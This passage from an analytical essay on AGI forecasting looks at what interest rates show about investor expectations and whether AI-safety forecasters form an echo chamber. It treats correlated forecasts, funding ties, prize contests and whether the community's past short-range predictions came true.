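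AI is probably not the only cause of the rise in real interest rates. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) links large jumps to new tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* (2026) attributes the rise to government borrowing and a loss of confidence in economic policy. A Reuters columnist suggests that investors may be responding to AI companies' spending plans. Heavy borrowing for data centres can raise rates even if lenders don't expect AI to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

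AI companies' spending may also indicate what informed people expect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a signal in favour of AGI because the companies are risking their own money, but warns that they may be spending mainly because they fear a competitor will get there first.

The low rates of 2022 are still good evidence that investors did not expect 30% growth or human extinction within ten years. They are weaker evidence that investors did not expect AGI, because an investor could expect AI to do all remote work by 2030 and also agree with Jones that physical work and other weak links would keep growth far below 30%.

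### Whether the forecasters form an echo chamber

Dettmers writes that Bay Area thinking about AGI comes from an "echo chamber" where people amplify the same ideas without criticism. If he is right, we would expect rationalists and effective altruists to take their ideas from one another, pay little attention to critics, and make worse forecasts as a result.

The communities share ideas, institutions and money. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions of people concerned about AI's existential risks. They found that community-building and research reinforce each other. A student might meet these ideas in a campus group, get career advice from people who hold them, and later read and write research on the community's forums. The FTX Future Fund,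 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's grantmaker, also spread the ideas in 2022 by funding organisations, media and research, until FTX went bankrupt.

Building separate institutions also has advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about AI's existential risks avoided some of academia's problems by working outside it, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A university department might never have funded Cotra's forecast, but it would have sent such a paper to reviewers who did not share her assumptions.

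Forecasters also defer to one another. When Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for coding uplift, he was deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He also used a private estimate of Greenblatt's, which outsiders can't check. Their forecasts are therefore not fully independent, and a standard formula gives the effect on a group of *n* equally good forecasters:

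**number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)**

If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, together they are worth only about 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more forecasters like them could never raise this above two. Nobody knows the correlation for AI forecasters, but they use the same data from METR and Epoch AI, so it could be high even if they never spoke to one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds it notable that a European policy assessment also considers AGI plausible by the 2030s, but that assessment reviewed the same evidence, so its agreement adds little.

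This deference has sometimes made forecasts less dramatic. Kokotajlo's colleagues pulled him towards a later date. Several people Cotra respects told her that her January predictions were too bold, but she now thinks they were somewhat too cautious. The sceptic who gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance by 2032 also admits to an impulse to raise that number towards other people's forecasts, and tries to resist it.

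That author also says that many people who expect AGI soon don't know that most experts disagree. This may be true of some EA Forum readers, but the best-known forecasters do know. The AI Futures Project has published a detailed reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, and it revised its model after titotal's critique. Erdil and Kokotajlo have worked in overlapping circles, though their timelines differ by well over a decade.

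Funders have also paid for opposing arguments. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would move its estimated probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to below 10% or above 45%. Open Philanthropy later held the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. It gave a first prize to the essay on interest rates, which argued for much later dates than Open Philanthropy's own researchers did.

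Ahmed and colleagues include prize competitions among the practices that sustain the community. A contest can sustain the community and still bring in real criticism, but its funder chooses the question and the judges. If the question asks for the probability of a future discovery, someone who thinks nobody can estimate that probability cannot answer it.

None of this shows whether the forecasts are wrong, because Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe how the community works, not to check its predictions. A group whose members read mostly one another's work can still be right, particularly if it started studying a question before other people did.

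If insularity had made these forecasters expect progress too early, their short-range predictions should have been consistently too fast. *AI 2027* was too fast, but Cotra's predictions for 2026 were, if anything, too slow, and the Forecasting Research Institute's outside experts seem to have underestimated progress even more. This sample is small and mostly concerns mathematics, coding and tests. It provides little evidence about forecasts of takeoff or explosive growth, which shared assumptions could distort the most because those assumptions can't yet be checked against events.
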